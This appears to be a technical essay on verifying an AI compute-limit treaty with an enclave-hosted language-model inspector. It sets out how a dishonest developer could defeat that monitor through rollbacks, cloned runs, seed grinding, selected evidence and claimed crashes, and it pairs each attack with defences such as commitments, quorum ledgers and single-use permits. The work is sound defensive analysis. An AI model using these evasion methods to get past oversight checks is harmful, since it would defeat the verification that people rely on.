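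The inspector sees the blockchain only through the developer's network, so the developer can show it a genuine but outdated copy, such as one that ends in March. *Blockchain and Trusted Computing* discusses a protocol by Kaptchuk and colleagues that lets processors with no memory of their own use a ledger to detect rollbacks. The protocol assumes that the processor always receives the ledger's latest state, but a dishonest host can prevent this.

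The partner can help because it has its own view of the blockchain. If it posts June's challenge there, the inspector can refuse any copy that does not contain the challenge. A copy that does contain it must also include every earlier entry, so March's file will fail. The inspector must also be able to tell the real blockchain from a private imitation, which it can do if a known group of members signs each block. The protection then depends on who those members are, as it does with ROTE.

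The code also has to enforce the check, which Secret Network's enclaves originally failed to do.

### Which side should run the machines

Suppose the developer runs *D* of the machines, the partner runs *P* and neutral countries run *N*, and the inspector waits for *q* replies. In the worst case, each side can make its own machines lose or misreport the record. The developer also decides which machines the inspector can reach.

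To stop the developer from erasing an entry, any two sets of *q* machines must share at least one that the developer does not run, so 2*q* − *n* must be at least *D* + 1. To stop the partner from blocking the inspector by switching off its machines, the remaining *n* − *P* machines must be enough for a quorum. Together these give

$$n\ge D+2P+1\qquad\text{and so}\qquad N\ge P+1$$

This applies ROTE's formula, counting the developer's machines as compromised and the partner's as silent. The neutral machines must outnumber the partner's.

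The partner may want to erase entries too. If it had an insider at the data centre, a rollback could restore questions that it had already used up. The table covers both sides:

| Developer's machines | Partner's | Neutral | Replies needed | Who could erase an entry alone? | Could the partner block the inspector? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 | Developer | No |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Partner, with an insider | Yes |
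| 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | Nobody | Yes |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | Developer, or partner with an insider | No |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | Nobody | No |

The fourth arrangement fails, although it looks fair. The developer lets the inspector store the number 8 on the developer's and partner's machines. The developer then erases the 8 from its own machine and lets the restarted inspector reach only that machine and the neutral one, which both return the older number, 7. If the developer could not tamper with its own enclave, three machines and a sound recovery procedure such as TEE-Rex's would be enough.

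For two countries, the third arrangement may be best. Each side keeps one machine, and the inspector continues only if both machines return the same number. A partner that blocks the inspector also loses the verdict, so it has limited reason to do so, though it might still try to make the developer look guilty this way. The developer could protect itself by keeping the partner's signed reply to every update and asking a third country to witness any refusal.

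In any arrangement, a side that controls a quorum controls the record and can confirm an old number with signatures that are all valid. A neutral country that secretly works for one side counts as part of that side.

### One flaw in every machine

The arithmetic also assumes that machines fail independently. If all four machines in the last arrangement use the same manufacturer's chips, a single software flaw could let the developer compromise all of them remotely, and tolerating one failure would not help. Each of the four should therefore use chips from a different manufacturer. Nimble's endorsers run on both Intel and AMD hardware, which shows that a mixed group is practical, but two manufacturers are not enough here, because one flaw could compromise two of the four machines even with an even split.

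Physical attacks spread less easily, since the developer would need access to each site. The partner doesn't need its own machine to be an enclave. It wants the number stored there to be right, so an ordinary well-guarded server would do. Enclaves are useful mainly on machines whose operators the other side distrusts.

Mixed hardware in the group does not protect the inspector itself. A developer that can break the chip the inspector runs on can forge the verdict, and the record of the latest state then no longer matters.

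### Setting up the group without a clone

The inspector can be given the wrong group even if every member of that group works correctly. The developer could start four copies of the helper program on one server and introduce them to the inspector as its group. Each copy would have the correct measurement. The developer could also run two complete groups, one for each clone of the inspector, and let both clones continue from 60 units.

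The list of members therefore has to come from outside. At the start of the treaty, each machine would generate its own key, its operator would show the other side that the key belongs to that machine, and both governments would sign the full list. The inspector would accept only replies authenticated with those keys and include the hash of the list in every report. The partner would then see at once if an inspector had used a different group of machines.

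A helper should keep its key only in memory, so that it returns as a new member after a restart. If it sealed the key to disk, the developer could start two copies of the helper, and one could store the number 8 while the other still held 7. Rollbaccine follows this rule. The customer or an independent service gives every restarted machine a new identity, and the new group excludes the old one. Otherwise an attacker could fake a crash, wait for the replacement to start, and then run both machines.

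Each replacement changes the list, and the developer might show the inspector an old list whose members it has kept running. To catch this, the partner has to remember the list's current version number and compare it with the one in the report, which it can do reliably because the developer has no control over the partner's records. Storing the version number in the group doesn't help, because the old group would confirm the old version.

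### Starting again with no saved state

All of these systems check whether a saved state is the latest one. A developer can avoid this check by supplying no saved state.

With Nimble, for example, an inspector without a file could create a new ledger and start from zero, and the endorsers would then protect that total as they would any other. As with a new counter, the remedy is for the partner to record the ledger's label when the treaty begins and reject reports that refer to any other ledger.

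But some jobs don't need a saved total. For example, the partner might ask whether one particular training run stayed below 30 units. The developer can again run ten fresh inspectors on one challenge and send the partner a favourable report. None of the ten has loaded an old file or written anything to the group, so the group's record is still correct and doesn't show the extra runs.

As with numbered verdicts, each inspector would have to register its run and the log's hash before opening the log. With a Nimble-style ledger, the ten inspectors would try to write the partner's challenge at the next free position, and nine would fail. The code would have to stop those nine permanently, because an inspector that tried the following position would get another run. Even with registration, the developer could rehearse on a private copy if the inspector's model is public.

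## Fixing inputs and randomness before the run

A ledger can count the inspector's registered runs but not trial runs on a private copy. Another approach is to make extra runs useless by having the inspector return the same verdict every time it is given the same logs.

A program can repeat its random choices exactly if it derives them all from one number, the *seed*. If the developer chose the seed, it could try thousands on a private copy of the program and use one that gave the result "kept". If the agreed image contained a permanent seed, the developer could try different versions of the logs against it. The treaty therefore needs a seed that nobody can predict until the logs are final.

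### Commitment first, challenge second

The developer can fix the logs without revealing them by sending the partner a *commitment*, a hash published in advance. Each job then has five steps:

1. The developer finishes the logs *x*, draws a random number *b* and sends the partner the commitment *C*.
2. The partner records *C*. Only then does it draw its challenge *n* and send it to the developer.
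3. The inspector receives the logs, *b*, *C* and *n*. It checks that *b* and the logs hash to *C*, and stops if they don't.
4. The inspector computes the seed *s* and takes every random choice from it, including the words of its reasoning and the log entries it decides to examine.
5. The hardware signs *d*, which covers the verdict *v*. The partner recomputes *d* with the *n* and *C* in its own records.

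The three hashes are

$$C=H\big(b\,\|\,H(x)\big)\qquad s=H\big(n\,\|\,b\,\|\,H(x)\big)\qquad d=H\big(n\,\|\,C\,\|\,H(w)\,\|\,v\big)$$

where *w* again stands for the model's weights. The developer cannot steer the seed, because it fixed *b* and *x* before it saw *n*. The partner can't steer it either, because it chooses *n* without knowing *b*. The number *b* also stops the partner from guessing at the contents of the logs and testing each guess against *C*.

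Once the partner has sent *n*, the weights, the logs and the seed are all fixed, and the verdict depends on nothing else:

$$v=f(w,x,s)$$

If the developer starts ten clones, all ten compute the same seed, so they make the same choices and return the same verdict. In the earlier example, a violator's chance of getting a pass stays at 10%, whereas ten independent runs would raise it to 65%.

The commitment has to cover everything the inspector reads. If the inspector keeps a running total, the sealed file that stores it is an input too, and a developer that could swap that file after seeing *n* would get another verdict. The partner must also accept only one commitment per job. Otherwise the developer could see a bad verdict, withdraw the commitment and start again with a new *b*.

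### The same steps in the wrong order

If the partner sends *n* before the developer commits, every hash still matches, but the developer can adjust the logs after seeing *n*. Adding a space to a comment changes H(*x*) and therefore the seed, which gives the inspector a new set of random choices. Choosing a new *b* has the same effect without changing the logs.

If the model is public, the developer can test versions on a private copy until one passes, then commit to that version and run the attested job once. A counter or shared ledger would correctly record a single run, but would not include the private tests.

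Let *p*ⱼ be the chance that version *j* of the logs passes with a random seed. A developer with several versions to choose from can then pass with probability

$$1-\prod_j(1-p_j)\ \text{ if the challenge comes first}\qquad\text{and}\qquad \max_j p_j\ \text{ if the commitment does}$$

With 29 versions that each pass 10% of the time, these come to 95% and 10%.

Leaving the logs out of the seed would not correct the wrong order, because the developer could still try all 120 orders of its five log files with the same seed.

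### A seed rule from 2023

An earlier rule for seeds did not use a challenge. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) examines how to check a company's account of the data behind a model. The company hands over a transcript containing the data, the code and copies of the model saved at intervals during training. A dishonest company might construct a false transcript backwards, by choosing starting weights or a data order that seems to lead to the model it already has.

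To prevent this, the company must derive its seed from the data:

$$s=H\big(H(d_1)\,\|\,H(d_2)\,\|\dots\|\,H(d_a)\,\|\,r\big)$$

The seed determines the starting weights and the order of training. Changing one bit of one data item changes both completely, so a forger can't adjust the data to reach a chosen result.

The last ingredient, *r*, is a 32-bit number that the company picks freely so that it can run several experiments on the same data, which gives it about 4.3 billion seeds to choose from. This freedom does little harm in the setting of Choi and colleagues, because a company that trains many models and keeps the best has not lied about its data. But under the treaty, a violator with a 10% chance of passing on each seed could find one that passes in about ten tries.

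The rule also requires all the data before training begins, so it does not cover reinforcement learning, which generates data during training. The treaty's logs are complete before the inspector opens them, but the staff give their answers during the interview, so rewinding needed separate treatment.

Later work goes further by letting the checking party make the random choice and by aiming to repeat a computation exactly. Choi and colleagues had to tolerate small differences, because two training runs with the same seed still ended with slightly different weights. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 Machine Intelligence Research Institute working paper by Cankaya, is an example of the newer approach.

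### Rounding in borderline cases

Two runs with the same seed can still produce different results. A computer rounds after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. When two words are almost equally likely, that difference can change which one the inspector writes next, and occasionally the verdict.

Cankaya lists five facts needed to reproduce a language model's arithmetic exactly: the type of chip, the exact weights, how the work was divided among chips, the software versions, and the *batch size* (the number of requests the chip handled together). Only the batch size changes while the model runs. With this information, a different kind of machine can imitate the original order of additions, and Cankaya demonstrated this on the small model Qwen3 4B. The treaty inspector's task is easier because the parties can settle all five in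 advance. The agreed image can specify the software and a batch size of one, and the partner can accept reports from only one type of chip.

If some variation between runs remained, it would help the developer only on logs close to the pass threshold. Suppose 8% of violating logs pass under their seed regardless of rounding, and another 4% have an even chance of passing on each run, depending on the rounding. A single run would then pass 10% of violating logs on average, and a developer that could rerun the job without limit would get 12% passed.

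### Choosing the evidence

The developer still decides what the logs look like before it commits to them, so although it cannot search for a lucky seed, it can search for a version that passes with more seeds. For example, it could run each of the 120 file orders through a private copy with a thousand random seeds. If the best order passed 30% of the time, committing to that order would raise the developer's chance of a pass from 10% to 30%.

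The parties can narrow the developer's choice of inputs. The inspector could use the seed to shuffle the files, so the developer's order would make no difference. A fixed template for log entries, without free-text comments, would remove most of the remaining choice. The developer could also commit to each day's logs at midnight, often before it knows whether the year's total will be a problem, so it could not rewrite March's entries in June.

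None of this helps with a training run that the developer never logged. A commitment proves that the evidence has not changed since the developer committed to it, but not that the evidence was complete or true at that time.

If the model is public, the developer can also work out the verdict as soon as *n* arrives, because it knows everything that goes into the seed. It cannot change an unfavorable verdict, but it can decline to run the job and blame a fault.

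### A permit that works once

The partner can prevent extra runs by withholding something the inspector needs and releasing it to a single enclave. The partner can tell that enclave from its clones by the key that each enclave generates when it starts and never saves, as in *Attestable Audits*. *The Forking Way* (Wilde, Gruel and colleagues, 2024), a review of 29 blockchain designs that use enclaves, recommends such keys as a defense against operators who rerun a program until they like its output.

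New keys alone would not stop the treaty's developer, which supplies the logs itself. A *single-use permit* adds something that only the partner can supply:

1. The developer sends its commitment *C* and starts the inspector, which generates its keys.
2. The hardware signs a report that contains *C* and the inspector's public key.
3. The partner's key server checks the report and confirms that it has issued no permit for this job. It marks the permit as used, encrypts the secret to the inspector's public key and sends it.
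4. The inspector decrypts the secret, does the job, returns the verdict and shuts down without saving anything.

A clone has different keys and cannot read the message. A restarted inspector has lost its keys, and the server will not send the secret again.

If the inspector model is private, the secret could be the key to its weights. If the model is public, withholding a key would achieve nothing, so the partner could withhold the list of questions instead. The developer might object, because a one-bit answer to a hidden question could reveal something outside the treaty. To address this, a neutral party could read the questions first, and the partner could commit to them and publish them later.

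The challenge, *n*, may be the best thing to keep secret. If the partner encrypts *n* to the inspector's key, the developer doesn't learn the seed and can't work out the verdict by running a private copy, even if the model is public. The developer also has less reason to object, since *n* is only a random number.

The permit requires the partner to keep a server online for every job, and if the server or the connection fails, no inspection can take place. An accidental power cut after step 3 wastes the permit, and the partner then has to decide whether to issue another.

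Everyone also has to trust the server's count. The server must mark the permit as used before sending the secret, since a crash between the two steps could otherwise lead it to issue a second one. Restoring the server from last week's backup may erase its record of this week's permits, so it is open to rollback just as the inspector is. The developer can't exploit this while the server is on the partner's premises, but other treaty members have to trust the partner's count unless several countries keep it together. A dishonest partner could also falsely claim to have sent a permit, so that the developer appears to be hiding a run. A neutral witness to each delivery would help settle such disputes.

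The permit also fails if the developer can restore a snapshot of the running inspector's memory, which would contain both the private key and the secret.

### Lotteries that operators could redraw

Blockchains that hold lotteries inside enclaves have faced a similar problem. In Hyperledger Sawtooth's lottery, described earlier, the shortest random wait wins. Intel developed this method, which LF Decentralized Trust's *Hyperledger Sawtooth Blockchain Security (Part One)* (2018) calls Proof of Elapsed Time. Operators own the machines, so they can try to draw again, like the treaty's developer.

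Wilde and colleagues describe a similar lottery in which requiring fresh results did not stop the operator from choosing among them. In Proof of Useful Work, an enclave carries out a customer's computation and then draws a number that decides whether the operator may add a block. The result includes the hash of the current block, so an old result can't be reused. But the operator can start several enclaves on the same block and publish whichever result wins, much as the developer could run ten inspectors on one challenge.

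*Proof of Luck* (Milutinovic, Wu and colleagues, 2016) uses a counter to prevent parallel draws in a design where the highest random number wins. The enclave raises the counter when it starts, draws its number, pauses, and releases the result only if the counter has not changed. If the operator starts another copy in the meantime, the counter rises and the first copy stops. The operator can still draw again later, but each draw requires a wait of one full round, which the paper sets at 15 seconds. By then the rest of the network has usually started the next round. But a two-hour treaty inspection job with a 24-hour deadline would leave time for twelve draws.

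The counters came from the SGX service that Intel later withdrew from Linux. Hyperledger Labs' *Proof of Elapsed Time 2* describes an experimental redesign that works without them.

Sawtooth accepted one registration per processor, made new members wait before they could compete, and tied each enclave to a counter. *Multi-Certificate Attacks Against Proof-of-Elapsed-Time And Their Countermeasures* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) showed that operators could still draw several times and submit the best result despite these defences. One flaw resembles putting the challenge before the commitment, because the waiting time depended partly on a value that the operator supplied and nobody else checked. An operator could vary that value until the wait was short. Sawtooth's developers fixed this by recording the value in the winner's certificate, where other members could compare it with the registered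 one. They also corrected the order of the counter checks, the error described earlier.

A third weakness was that an operator with a short wait could still sometimes produce several certificates before the round closed and choose the one that gave it the best prospects in the next round. Wang and colleagues calculated that in a network of 100 computers this raised the chance of winning the next round from 1% to 29%. That seems too high, because their formula adds the probabilities of producing at least two certificates (73%), at least three (53%) and so on, as if these cases didn't overlap. Counting each case once gives roughly 5%, which is still five times a fair share.

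Wang and colleagues' remedy is to hide the result of the draw until the wait is over. The enclave reveals one short stretch of waiting at a time, and after each stretch it randomly either ends the wait or adds another. This raised processor use from 0.4% to between 0.7% and 1.8%. Encrypting the treaty's challenge similarly hides the outcome from the developer while the developer can still act on it. Wang and colleagues also considered allowing each computer only one draw per round, enforced with a counter and sealed records. A computer that was merely slow would then lose its turn, much as an honest developer loses its permit in a power cut.

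### Tests for winning too often

Sawtooth also checked whether anyone won suspiciously often. In a network where each computer should win a share *p* of the blocks, a computer with *k* wins in *m* blocks gets the score

$$z=\frac{k-mp}{\sqrt{mp(1-p)}}$$

The network rejects a new block if its creator's score is above a cut-off. *On Security Analysis of Proof-of-Elapsed-Time (PoET)* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2017) lists four possible cut-offs, from 1.645 to 3.075. With 100 computers and 1,000 blocks, a fair share is 10 wins. A cut-off of 2.575 allows 18, so a cheating computer could win 80% more than its share without having a block rejected. Wang and colleagues add that an operator with several computers could let them take turns.

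Chen and colleagues' criticism applies to any statistical test. In a large network, some honest computer will be much luckier than average. An attacker that has broken the enclaves on some machines can make each of them imitate that computer, and no test can distinguish them from it. They showed that the share of machines an attacker needs falls towards zero as the network grows, whereas in Bitcoin it stays at half the computing power. The share falls slowly, in proportion to log log *n* / log *n* for *n* computers.

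Bowman, Das and colleagues (2021) reached a more favourable conclusion in *On Elapsed Time Consensus Protocols*. They proved that a simplified form of the protocol, with a slightly improved version of the test, is secure even without enclaves if a somewhat larger majority of members is honest. A limit on how often each member can win provides much of the security that the designers had expected from the hardware.

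The treaty partner can't use this test for inspections. In a lottery most members lose most rounds, so frequent wins stand out. But a compliant developer passes 95% of its inspections, so twelve passes in twelve months give a score of only 0.8. Exceeding even the lowest cut-off would take 52 straight months of passes, and an honest developer has a 7% chance of achieving that.

### Sampling from records committed in advance

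The partner can also choose at random which records to check, after the developer has committed to all of them. In Cankaya's design for rival states, for example, devices called *network taps* copy the traffic entering and leaving a group of AI chips and hash it as it passes. Both sides keep the hashes, and the operator keeps the data. Later, the verifying party picks hashes at random, and the operator has to supply the matching data to a sealed-off set of computers inside its own data centre. Those computers repeat the work and check it against the rules.

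An operator that can't produce a record, or produces one that doesn't match its hash, fails the check outright, so it gains nothing by deleting records that look bad.

The formula for at least one pass in repeated runs also gives the chance that random checks find at least one violation, if each check is reliable:

| Records checked | If 1% break the rules | If 0.1% do |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
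| 300 | 95% | 26% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 63% |
| 3,000 | nearly 100% | 95% |

The number of samples needed hardly depends on the total number of records, so checking a huge data centre need not take more samples than checking a small one. If the inspector misses one violation in ten, independently each time, the partner needs about 11% more samples, but more samples won't help if a single disguise fools the inspector every time.

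The treaty's developer could commit to its logs in a form that suits sampling. Choi and colleagues suggest a *Merkle tree*, which hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and so on until one hash remains. That last hash commits the developer to every entry, but the developer can still reveal a single entry and prove that it belongs to the log by supplying a few other hashes. For a log of a million entries, the proof needs 20 hashes, or 640 bytes.

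To check a compute limit, the partner should sample log entries in proportion to the compute they declare. Suppose the log has 100,000 entries, and the developer has labelled a 20-unit training run as testing. If that run takes up only 20 entries, a uniform random sample of 3,000 has just a 45% chance of including any of them. If the true total is 115 units, each draw weighted by compute has a 17% chance of selecting the run, and 16 draws have a 95% chance of finding it. This fails if the developer has also understated the run's size, because its entries are then less likely to be selected.

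The taps also limit the developer's choice of evidence, because a device that the partner relies on hashes the traffic as it passes, before the developer knows which records the partner will request. Cankaya doesn't rely on enclaves, arguing that rival states are unlikely to trust the same chip. Instead, the operator and the verifying party each use their own computers and release a result only if the outputs match. The full design has not been built, and it depends on guards, inspections and shielding to stop data from bypassing the taps.

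It also works better for monitoring models in use than for monitoring training. A model in use receives requests and sends answers across the boundary, where a tap can record them, but most training traffic passes between chips. To cover training, the partner would have to draw the boundary around an entire training cluster or tap the much faster internal network. Cankaya lists tapping that network cheaply and at scale as an open problem.

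## Missing runs, claimed crashes and permitted repeats

Machines crash, so a treaty that relies on a two-hour computation needs a rule for jobs that never finish. The developer can exploit that rule by starting the inspector, stopping it when a bad verdict looks likely, reporting a power failure and asking the partner for a new challenge. It can also let the run finish, read the verdict "exceeded", delete the report and claim the same failure. The new challenge gives the inspector a new random seed, which creates another chance of an error in the developer's favour.

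*Fairness in an Unfair World*, by Choudhuri, Green and colleagues, describes the same trick in an auction. Alice learns before anyone else that she has lost, so she can "abort, claim a network failure, and try again" with a bid just above the winning one. Cryptographers call a protocol *fair* if either every party learns the result or nobody does. Without special hardware, no two-party protocol can be fair for every function.

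Enclaves are of limited help here. Pass, Shi and Tramèr proved in *Formal Abstractions for Attested Execution Secure Processors* that two parties can compute any function fairly if both have a secure processor with a trusted clock. If only one party has such a processor, fairness is impossible in general, and under the treaty only the developer has one. Some functions, such as a coin toss, can still be computed fairly, so the two sides could at least use the developer's processor to agree on a random seed.

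All this matters only if the developer doesn't know the verdict in advance. If the model is public and the developer knows the challenge, it could work out the verdict on a private copy, so we assume here that the partner encrypts the challenge to the inspector's key.

### Who reads the verdict first

The developer wants to read the verdict before it is sent, to check that it is only one bit and leaks no training secrets. The partner wants it sent unread, because a developer that can read a verdict can suppress it. Both requests are reasonable, but they conflict. If the developer is allowed to block a leak, it can also block an unfavorable verdict, and the partner can't tell which happened because it sees only that nothing arrived.

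The inspector could encrypt the verdict to the partner's key, pad the message so that "kept" and "exceeded" have the same length, and release it at a fixed time so that the length of the run doesn't reveal the verdict. The developer then has to decide whether to forward the message without knowing what it says. *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, by Aumann and Lindell, studies parties that will cheat if they expect to get away with it. Its stronger definitions similarly require a cheating party to commit to cheating before it sees any output, since otherwise it could take the risk only when the result made it worthwhile.

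The drawback is that a 256-byte ciphertext has room for 2,048 bits, and the developer can't tell by looking at it whether it contains only one. The developer has to rely on the agreed code to accept a single bit from the language model and encrypt it. If the code derives the encryption randomness from the seed, the developer can also detect a leak afterwards, though not undo it. Once the partner has confirmed delivery, the inspector can show the developer the verdict and that randomness, and the developer can repeat the encryption and compare the results.

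Alternatively, the inspector can commit to the verdict before revealing it. It picks a random number *r* and releases the hash H(*r* ‖ *v*). Once the partner has signed a receipt for the hash, the inspector shows *r* and *v* to the developer, who reads them and passes them on. A developer that refuses to pass them on can't claim that the run never finished. It can't easily blame a crash either, because the inspector can seal *r* and *v* to disk before releasing the hash and produce them again after a restart. The developer still has to send 32 bytes that it cannot yet interpret.

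Choudhuri and colleagues use a public log to let both parties read the result at the same moment. The parties first compute the result in encrypted form. Each has chosen a secret random number, and the two numbers together form a release token. A party's enclave decrypts the result only when it receives proof that the token is on the log, where the other party can see it.

If everyone knew the token beforehand, a cheating party could abort as soon as it had the ciphertext, before the other side received a copy, and then decrypt alone. The token therefore needs two halves, so that an honest party can withhold its half until it has the ciphertext. The token is small enough to fit in a website certificate, so the existing public logs of those certificates could hold it. But the partner would need its own enclave, and the developer would lose the chance to read the verdict first.

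Even if the verdict is hidden, a developer that broke the limit already knows it did. It expects "exceeded" nine times out of ten, and if a missing verdict is penalized less than a bad one, it will never deliver any. The treaty could therefore record any job with no valid verdict by the deadline as "exceeded". The developer then gains nothing by suppressing a verdict, even if it reads every message first.

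Counting a missing result as a failure penalizes honest developers. A compliant developer that passes 95% of its completed runs has a 46% chance of at least one false "exceeded" in twelve monthly jobs. If 2% of jobs return no result for innocent reasons, counting those as failures raises the chance of at least one failure to 58%. The partner could also cause a missing result by cutting the connection.

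Combining two rules may work best. The developer may rerun a job until the partner holds the hash of its verdict. After that, a missing verdict counts as a failure, because the inspector can recover the verdict after any ordinary crash.

### Answering a crash with the same challenge

Whether a second run is harmful depends mostly on which challenge the partner sends. Aumann and Lindell think a protocol can usually treat a party that halts as a cheat, even though honest computers crash too. Each party can save its input and random choices to disk, and save every incoming message before answering it, so that a crashed machine can resume where it stopped. They say a crash that also destroyed the disk at the critical moment would be "highly suspicious".

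The treaty's inspector can recover in a similar way, because it derives its seed from the challenge and the committed logs. If the partner resends the old challenge after a claimed crash, the inspector repeats the interrupted job and reaches the same verdict. With single-use permits, the partner would encrypt the old challenge to the new enclave's key. The developer then gains almost nothing by stopping a run, except on borderline logs where a rounding difference might change the verdict.

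Aumann and Lindell also give a stricter definition, under which nobody may accuse an honest party merely for halting. They call it highly desirable but possibly too inefficient, because their main protocol would need a less efficient building block.

### What a crash allowance gives away

Some inspectors can't repeat a run exactly, and some partners may insist on a new challenge every time. An allowance of *c* excused crashes then gives the developer up to *c* + 1 attempts. By the formula for at least one pass, a violator succeeds with probability

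$$1-(1-q)^{c+1}$$

With *q* = 0.10, one excused crash raises the violator's chance from 10% to 19%, and two raise it to 27%.

An allowance for excused crashes that only covers honest developers' needs can still help a violator. If 2% of jobs crash, two excused crashes a year would be enough for an honest developer in more than 99 years out of 100. But a violator can save both for the one job it expects to fail, which gives it three attempts and nearly triples its chance of passing that job.

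These figures assume that the developer sees each verdict before it claims a crash. It may have only a hint, such as a run that takes unusually long. Let *s* be the chance that the hint appears in a run that is heading for "exceeded", and *f* the chance that it appears in a run heading for "kept". A developer with one excused crash, which it uses if the first run shows the hint, passes with probability

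$$q+q(1-q)(s-f)$$

With *s* = 0.7 and *f* = 0.3, the chance is 13.6%. If the hint is worthless, *s* equals *f* and the chance stays at 10%, which is the benefit of hiding the verdict and fixing its release time.

The partner can also treat a claimed crash as evidence. Suppose violators read every verdict and claim a crash whenever the first one is bad. Violators would then produce a crash followed by a pass 8.8% of the time, and compliant developers 1.9% of the time, so this sequence would make a violation more likely. If only one violator in ten behaved like this, the sequence would have a likelihood ratio of about 1.8 in favour of compliance, compared with 9.5 for a pass at the first attempt. An honest developer therefore has good reason to prevent real crashes, for example by buying a backup battery.

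### When a record of runs is complete

To apply any such rule, the partner has to know how many runs there were. Each receipt in Tsyrulnikov's draft has a sequence number that should rise by one with every receipt, but the numbering starts again whenever the workload restarts, so it doesn't show the total number of runs across restarts. If the developer starts the inspector ten times and keeps one receipt, that receipt has the first number in its session, and nothing appears to be missing.

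The draft is frank about this. It calls the number informational, and notes that compromised software could write any value it liked. A gap may indicate a missing receipt, but an unbroken sequence doesn't prove that the owner submitted every receipt. A transparency log has the same limitation. The draft names four possible additions, without specifying any of them in detail:

- **Mandatory submission** obliges the developer to log every receipt. By itself this is only a promise, because nobody would notice a breach.
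- **Monotonic counters** keep their value through a restart, so a hidden run leaves a gap.
- **A manifest for each session** lists all the receipts from that session. It would reveal a deleted receipt, but not a session that the developer hides entirely or stops before the manifest exists.
- **Inclusion proofs that clients enforce** mean that a client rejects any receipt without proof that it is in the log.

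The last of these suits a commercial service, where every request has a customer who would notice a missing receipt, but nobody is waiting for a receipt from a hidden treaty run. The partner would demand proof for the one "kept" verdict it received and would never ask about the nine others.

For the treaty, a complete record would have to meet four conditions:

1. The inspector can't open the logs until the record has an entry for the run, including the challenge and the commitment to the logs.
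2. Every entry ends in a verdict, a reported fault or a missed deadline.
3. The partner can find out the latest entry for itself, so that the developer can't cut off the end of the record.
4. The partner accepts verdicts from one record only, which it identified when the treaty began.

Ordinary logging does not meet the first condition, because most logs record what has already happened, whereas here a run must not start until its entry is logged. *Giving State to the Stateless*, by Kaptchuk, Green and Miers, shows that a protected device without memory of its own can use a public ledger to run programs that need to remember earlier steps. The inspector could similarly require proof that its starting entry is on a ledger before it decrypts anything.

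The record of runs also has to be secure. Mishra, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026), in *Pirateship*, warn that many recent append-only logs depend on enclaves, and that attacks on enclaves, though rare, undermine those logs' guarantees. If the developer kept the record on its own enclaves, a single compromise could let it both forge a verdict and erase the evidence of other runs.

Even a record that meets all four conditions leaves out rehearsals on a private copy of the model.

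### A ledger of rejected appeals

The auditor-in-a-box, the prototype in which a language model judges private data under a plan that both sides have signed, applies the idea of a full record to appeals. Its designers expect the model to sometimes flag innocent material. The flagged party then has a limited time to supply evidence that clears it. That party might correct a typing error that caused the flag and ask the model to look again, or propose another question whose answer would clear it. For example, a suspicious mention of a public figure might turn out to be the internal name of a product.

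A dishonest party could use the same procedure to search for an edit that gets past the model. The designers therefore propose a public append-only ledger for each plan, which records every rejected query and every appeal. When an appeal succeeds, a language model inside the enclave adds a summary of a few words, such as "Corrected a misspelled name." An honest party's ledger should show an occasional correction that worked the first time, while a search for a passing edit would show up as a series of rejections.

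The trail can completely change the meaning of a pass. Suppose the treaty's inspector returns "exceeded", then rejects one appeal and accepts the next. If the three verdicts were independent, a violator would produce this sequence 8.1% of the time and a compliant developer only 0.24% of the time, so the record would count against the developer by 34 to 1. Without the ledger, the partner would see a pass. (In practice, confusing but harmless logs might cause several rejections in a row, so a trail like this is better grounds for questions than for a penalty.)

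The ledger counts only appeals made through the box, so either party can first practise on its own copy of the model and then file the one appeal it knows will work. The ledger also needs protection from the operator, who could restore an older copy that lacks the latest rejections.

### Rollbacks that leave a trace

An honest developer sometimes needs to restore an old state. Suppose a software fault makes the inspector seal April's total as 950 units instead of 95. Both sides would want to return to March's file and reread April's log, but they couldn't if a counter blocked every rollback.

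*It's a Feature, Not a Bug* (Burke, Vahldiek-Oberwagner and colleagues, 2025) proposes REBOUND, a system that permits such a repair and records it. REBOUND never moves the counter backwards. If March's file is version 7 and the faulty one is version 8, it keeps version 8 in the history and creates a version 9 with the contents of version 7, a pointer to their source, and a note of who ordered the change and why.

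A trusted program called the reference monitor handles every change. It keeps a catalogue of versions, a list of named snapshots and an audit log, and combines the hashes of all three:

$$R = H\big(H_{\text{versions}}\,\|\,H_{\text{snapshots}}\,\|\,H_{\text{log}}\big)$$

The monitor seals *R* together with the counter, so an attacker can't pair an up-to-date log with an outdated list of permitted versions. If the administrators forbid returning to a version, the monitor keeps its entry and adds a withdrawal marker, so a later auditor can distinguish a deliberate withdrawal from a deletion.

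Each operation writes one record of its planned action and another when it finishes. If the machine crashes in between, recovery raises the counter by two, a technique taken from Ariadne. Suppose the counter is at 9 and the developer crashes the monitor while it is preparing version 10. After recovery the counter is at 11, so no half-finished version 10 can become valid.

The record of an intention seems to be protected only once the operation completes and the monitor seals a new *R*. A developer that crashed an operation might therefore be able to delete the record of what it was attempting, although the jump of two would still reveal that a recovery had taken place. For the record of inspections to be complete, the monitor would have to seal the intention before the inspector opened the logs.

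Burke and colleagues tested REBOUND on software releases, where companies often have to withdraw a faulty version. REBOUND added less than a second to simple builds and under 5% to complex ones. Their security argument is informal, and they don't settle how to choose among several recovery points after a crash. They also accept that an administrator with the right permissions can order a harmful rollback but can't hide it. Under the treaty, a rollback should therefore need both sides' signatures.

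### Several runs by agreement

So far, extra runs have been something for the partner to prevent. If the partner sees all of them, they can make the inspection more accurate, because one run of an unreliable inspector is weak evidence. The result depends on the rule for combining the verdicts. The following table assumes five independent runs, a violator that passes 10% of single runs and a compliant developer that passes 95%:

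| Rule for five runs | Violator passes | Compliant developer passes | Likelihood ratio of a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one pass is enough | 41% | nearly 100% | 2.4 |
| A majority must pass | 0.86% | 99.9% | 117 |
| All five must pass | 0.001% | 77% | about 77,000 |

Requiring a majority of five runs to pass is better for both sides than relying on a single run. It makes the violator about twelve times less likely to pass, and an honest developer almost never fails. The parties have to agree on the number of runs and the rule beforehand, and each run needs its own place in the record. A violator that could secretly repeat the set of five runs would have an 8% chance of getting at least one passing majority in ten sets.

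The figures for the majority rule rely heavily on independence. In the earlier case, 80% of violating logs never pass and the other 20% pass half the time, so a single run passes 10% of violating logs on average. For the logs that pass half the time, a majority of five runs also comes out "kept" half the time. The majority rule therefore passes 10% as well, and the partner gains nothing from the four extra runs.

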